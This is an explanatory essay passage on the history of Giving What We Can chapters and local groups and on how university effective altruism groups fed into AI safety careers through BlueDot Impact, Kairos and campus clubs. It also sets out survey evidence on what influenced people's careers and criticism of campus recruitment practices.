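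One for the World expected to raise over $140,000 a year once that year's MBA class graduated, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *How Penn students are trying to be more efficient in their charitable giving*. Matching that would take about 23 people earning $60,000 and giving a tenth, and only four students had joined Penn's Giving What We Can chapter in its pledge drive the year before. The comparison slightly overstates One for the World's advantage, because business graduates earn more than most and some of the $140,000 would probably have gone to charity anyway, but the sum is still large for such a modest request. One for the World spread to the business schools at Harvard and MIT. According to Wharton, Penn's business school, the group's first undergraduate chapter was at Penn.

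### Bringing back groups for givers

Giving What We Can began relaunching local groups in 2023. People had been asking for them since the organisation's revival in 2020, and staff acknowledged that some of its strongest growth had come from the former chapters. Effective altruism groups had in theory taken over the chapters' work, but donors often didn't feel they belonged there. Many of these groups ran demanding courses, put careers first and leaned towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. People who came to giving events tended to care more about global health, and to want a pleasant evening more than a new social circle.

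It is hard to say how many pledges Giving What We Can lost because of the change. It gained 945 in the year to November 2016, about 900 in 2024 and about 1,100 in 2025, so the yearly number barely rose even though effective altruism became far better known. The loss of the chapters might be one reason. However, only 16% of new members in the 2016 to 2017 campaign had first heard of Giving What We Can through a chapter, and MacAskill's book alone had brought in 12% of pledgers since July 2015.

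The new groups differed from the old chapters. They were based in large cities, with London, New York, Berlin and Sydney among the first planned, and volunteers were to hold an event about every three months. In *GWWC London Group co-leads' reflections on our first event*, London's leaders, Paterson, Melchin and Rouse, described themselves as volunteers with day jobs outside effective altruism. One for the World lent staff time to support the groups. Giving What We Can planned to try five to ten groups for a year. It would expand the programme if the groups attracted enough new people, some of those people pledged or began donating regularly, and members became more engaged than people without a group.

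Giving What We Can ended its support for groups that used its name on 31 March 2025. In *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025), staff explained that they were too busy to oversee the groups, which were valuable to existing members but hadn't been "a major driver of growth". This is consistent with what they had said about the chapters, because a chapter met new students every autumn, many of whom had never thought about how much to give, while a quarterly social in London mostly attracts people who already donate. Each group had received only $250 a year, so ending the support mainly saved staff time. Giving What We Can also handed its Giving Games to the Centre for Effective Altruism that spring.

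*GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) leaves the decision in place. Giving What We Can now has over 10,000 people signed up to the 10% Pledge, but it can see the donations of only about 30% of them, and it has weak evidence that many of the others aren't giving what they promised. In 2015 its staff valued chapters partly because they kept existing members involved, so local groups might help keep pledgers involved even if they recruit nobody.

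In 2026 Giving What We Can still asks students to give 1% of their spending money until they graduate and 10% of their income afterwards, and its *Student pledge* invites them to pledge with their university group. In London, givers still meet, now as the London Effective Giving Community, which holds a monthly social and welcomes people who have pledged either 1% or 10%.

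## From student groups to AI safety careers, 2018 to 2026

Volunteers ran the early chapters around their lectures and exams. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism started giving grants to people who built local groups, and it later paid organisers at a few universities through a Campus Specialist programme. *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* explains that the Centre closed that programme in 2022 and sent the organisers to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, whose new University Organizer Fellowship would pay them instead. Nitasha Tiku reported in *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (The Washington Post, 2023) that undergraduate leaders could receive $80,000 a year, $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. The Centre also ran an accelerator programme that gave first-time organisers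 a mentor, and it expected to help about 20 groups start in a single semester.

Most newcomers began with an introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course of several weeks. Columbia EA (2025) advertised an eight-week one. Dave Banerjee, a former president of the Columbia group, summarized the course, with deliberate exaggeration, in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). In his telling, students started with how much good their time and money could do and how widely charities differ, then spent a week on animals. The next three weeks covered human extinction, longtermism and AI. Students discussed their own views in the seventh week and heard about conferences, retreats and the San Francisco Bay Area in the eighth.

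Students who wanted to work on AI could then take a specialised course, often AI Safety Fundamentals, whose curriculum an OpenAI employee had developed. After that they could apply to a research programme such as SPAR, where students work on a project with a mentor, and then apply for jobs.

Gabriel Mukobi was one exception to this order. He was worried about farm animals when he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and he had found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. In the summer of 2022 he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented the students, the roots represented the most promising of them, and the trunk represented the pipeline into the field. A year later, 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses.

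### Cambridge and BlueDot Impact

The Giving What We Can chapter at Cambridge merged into EA Cambridge in 2017. In 2021, reading groups there grew into BlueDot Impact, which now runs some of the largest courses on AI safety.

Jamie Bernardi, one of its founders, started a science degree at Cambridge in 2015. In *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his college magazine, he recalled finding friends who shared his interest in overlooked problems. He then spent two years as a machine learning engineer, working on software that recognised sounds such as breaking glass. In his spare time he worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on an algorithm that plans for the worst case and requests human help when its next action might do harm. He left his job to do that research full time and met his two co-founders in Cambridge. One of them had drafted courses on several world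 problems and needed somebody to develop the one on AI safety.

Bernardi began running AI Safety Fundamentals in 2021 and meant to continue his research alongside it, but the courses soon took up most of his time. In August 2022 the team founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a foundation. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 people trained in 2022, 900 in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. These are probably running totals, since only about 2,500 people took its courses in 2024. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million, including $25 million in 2025, and has given $12.6 million in grants to people who want to change careers or start projects. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026 and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

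Former participants work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but BlueDot doesn't say how many. Some would have found such jobs anyway. In early 2025 BlueDot accepted only 28% of applicants to its technical course, so it was choosing people who already had the skills and desire to enter the field. If one participant in fifty changed career because of a course, that would still be 200 people, compared with the roughly one thousand who attended the largest conference on catastrophic risks from AI in 2024.

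The chapter deserves some of the credit because it was part of what became EA Cambridge. But Bernardi's article mentions neither the chapter nor EA Cambridge, and he was already doing AI safety research when he met his co-founders. Without the student group, he would probably have stayed in the field as a researcher, and the courses might have started later or somewhere else.

### Groups for AI safety alone

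Students also started groups that dealt only with AI safety. Universities had almost none at the start of the decade and about 70 by autumn 2024, many of which had split off from effective altruism groups.

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in 2022, after students had spent a semester handing out *The Precipice*, Ord's book on human extinction, and holding reading groups and weekly dinners. The founders then wrote individually to people they knew were interested, and nearly all joined. At the Monday meetings, members ate dinner, read research papers in silence for about half the time, and then discussed them. Within three months the team had more than 15 active members, nearly all of whom were seriously considering careers in AI safety. The founders thought the earlier outreach explained much of this success. The team's clearest link to Giving What We Can is Ord, one of the society's founders.

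Princeton AI Alignment has run a reading group on AI safety fundamentals and planned a research fellowship and hackathons. It advertises on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but its short description there doesn't mention Princeton's effective altruism group. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's MARS programme pairs students with research mentors.

At Penn, students concerned about AI have gathered in the effective altruism club itself. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the revived club's first general meeting. Since the old club had lapsed, the chapter that O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Buckley built in 2014 probably had little to do with the new members' interest in AI.

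Some AI safety organisers want more distance from effective altruism. At a workshop in August 2024, nine of them disagreed that it was fine to hold social events with their university's effective altruism club, and three or four agreed. Those who disagreed worried that the movement's reputation would put off students who were curious about AI.

AI safety groups and effective altruism groups now have separate funders too. In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a spinout of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism groups apply to the Centre itself. In its announcement that year, Kairos offered each new group $500 to start with, a larger budget later and regular calls with an experienced organiser. It mentioned stipends only for some graduate students, so undergraduates can probably no longer expect a salary.

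Kairos (2026) has since raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The money will also pay for workshops, research training and an incubator for new organisations. Its programme for student groups has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Kairos found about 80 past participants in its programmes who now work full time at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each name. Kairos believes that a large fraction of them got there mainly because of its programmes, and one of its reasons is that many had no contact with any others. The 80 include people who took part in SPAR, though, so the figure doesn't show how many careers began in a student group.

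### What people in the field gave credit to

Open Philanthropy had tried to measure the effect of student groups more directly. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing longtermist work or interested in it. Some worked on AI safety and others on other long-run risks. Staff and their advisers mostly invited people they knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* used two methods to divide up the credit that respondents gave to different influences.

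| Influence | Share of credit among 34 named influences | Share when conversations with particular people also count |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Particular people | not counted | about 30% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10–20% | about 10% |

Groups did better on an open question in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), which asked respondents to list the few things that had helped them most. Respondents named effective altruism groups far more often than any other influence. University groups received about two-thirds to three-quarters of the credit that went to groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40 to 55% of it. That is very roughly 4 to 11% of the credit for all 34 influences. The share for former chapters is smaller, since Harvard's group probably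 wasn't one.

Princeton's result makes it harder to trace AI safety work back to the chapters, because an early chapter evidently didn't guarantee a strong group later. Princeton had one of the first American chapters, yet Rose listed it with MIT as a place where groups could have had much more effect. Two respondents had first met the ideas at Princeton in Singer's class.

The figures for MIT are a different reason for doubt. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, compared with 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which each have almost three times as many undergraduates. MIT produced more than twice as many respondents per undergraduate, although its group received little credit. Strong technical students may enter this work without a strong group, or they may join one elsewhere later. The funder and its advisers may also have known more people from MIT.

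The survey has other weaknesses. It mostly missed people who joined a group and lost interest, or who were put off. Respondents had to remember what influenced them years earlier, and a fair number had founded or run the groups they praised. Rose thought most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018, when chapters were turning into effective altruism groups, so the results provide little evidence about earlier chapters or later AI safety clubs.

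Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a larger survey of the effective altruism community that anyone in the movement can take. In Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, 36.8% of respondents said a group had been important in getting them involved. The share was 30.6% in the 2024 survey, the most recent, which had 2,078 respondents. Only about 8% had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group, compared with 17.9% through someone they knew and 15.8% through 80,000 Hours. A group was important to 40.5% of highly engaged respondents but only 19% of the others, so groups seem to be better at deepening people's involvement than at introducing them to effective altruism. But regular attendance at a group is also one sign of being engaged, and a person can be highly engaged without working on AI.

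Fewer people now discover effective altruism through Giving What We Can. One reader of the 2022 results pointed out that part of the decline came from turning its chapters into effective altruism groups in about 2017. Students who would once have discovered effective altruism through Giving What We Can now often came across effective altruism first and Giving What We Can later.

### Where the founders and early members went

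Nick Beckstead's career is the most direct link between the first American chapter and AI safety. He helped start the chapter at Rutgers in 2010, and his 2013 doctoral thesis argued that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy, where he was responsible for grants on risks from AI. He later led the FTX Future Fund, a large longtermist funder, until FTX collapsed in 2022. The chapter can't have recruited him, since he helped create it. His interest in moral philosophy probably led him to both the chapter and the thesis, although he may have met people he later worked with through the chapter.

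Similarly, Ord shifted his focus from global poverty to human extinction, and in *The Precipice* he judged AI to be the largest extinction risk of the coming century. Kuhn, who built up the Harvard group, spent years at Wave, a mobile money company in Africa, before he joined Anthropic.

Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Before university, she took the 10% Pledge and started a society at her school. Her career shows that some people who pledged also went into AI safety, but no university chapter could have introduced her to the pledge or to AI safety.

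The Warwick group's former members are somewhat better evidence, because many joined after the group was founded and at least three went into AI safety or governance.

A convincing case would be a student who joined a chapter to fight poverty, had no earlier interest in AI, and changed careers because of people they met there. Mukobi comes close, since he changed his mind about AI after joining a group. But that group was a Stanford effective altruism club, and he joined it about ten years after the Rutgers launch, when AI was already one of the movement's main causes.

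### Criticism of campus recruitment

Tiku's report included several critics of the campus groups. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's work on ethical AI, said the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms deciding who gets a mortgage. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, agreed that algorithmic racism needed a robust response. He said that both problems came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended, and that the larger risks got too little attention because people found them speculative. Levine's argument explains why a funder might choose the topic, but it doesn't show that students were hearing both sides.

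Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, worried that students were learning from online forums, where authors revised their posts in response to comments, and that "the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi's plan for Stanford AI Alignment supports this view, because it proposed to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat, but ChatGPT had convinced him that AI safety deserved some attention. By the summer of 2023, Stanford's computer science department was preparing a regular AI safety class, taught by a postdoctoral fellow.

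Banerjee had experienced the recruitment himself. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then went to a retreat. Almost everyone there told him AI safety was the most important cause. He went home convinced and didn't start to doubt his reasons until several months later.

He then made what he considered the same mistake with other people. At the end of one fellowship he asked his five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, but he encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses. He didn't follow up with the other three. A group that does this every term will soon consist mostly of people worried about AI, even if nobody changes their mind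 during the course.

Banerjee also objected to organisers' pay. He called his own "outrageous" and doubted that the money made organisers work much harder, since most came from wealthy families. He suggested paying only students who needed it. He added that he probably overestimated how much the discussion leaders influenced anyone, because the people who stayed usually held similar views before they arrived. If so, the groups were less manipulative than he feared, but they also deserve less credit for their members' careers.

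Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that they shared many of his concerns. They interviewed organisers and posed counterarguments, and most often refused support because an organiser agreed with the ideas without understanding them. They defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big decisions, but said people should have other friends to go back to. One staff member recalled that a stipend had replaced several part-time jobs at university. Organisers now had to ask for stipends, and the Centre was considering ending them.

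MacAskill responded that AI safety should have its own movement. He thought local groups found it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions, and he feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA". Another reader objected that people who chose AI safety for effective altruist reasons shouldn't have to leave. The separate student groups and funders have since partly achieved what MacAskill wanted, although a student who starts in an AI safety club is even less likely to spend a week on global poverty first.

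More recently, a reader of Kairos's announcement asked whether its training might speed up AI companies. Some of the people it trains could end up making AI more powerful, and safety research can itself help companies move faster. A student organiser replied that Kairos screens applicants carefully, and that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile because far fewer people work on safety. If 900 people were making AI more capable and 100 were making it safer, adding 50 to each group would increase the first by about 6% and the second by 50%. That would help if the balance between the groups matters most, but do harm if the field mainly needs more time. The reader wasn't satisfied, and wanted a serious programme to encourage people to quit if they concluded that their work was making things worse.
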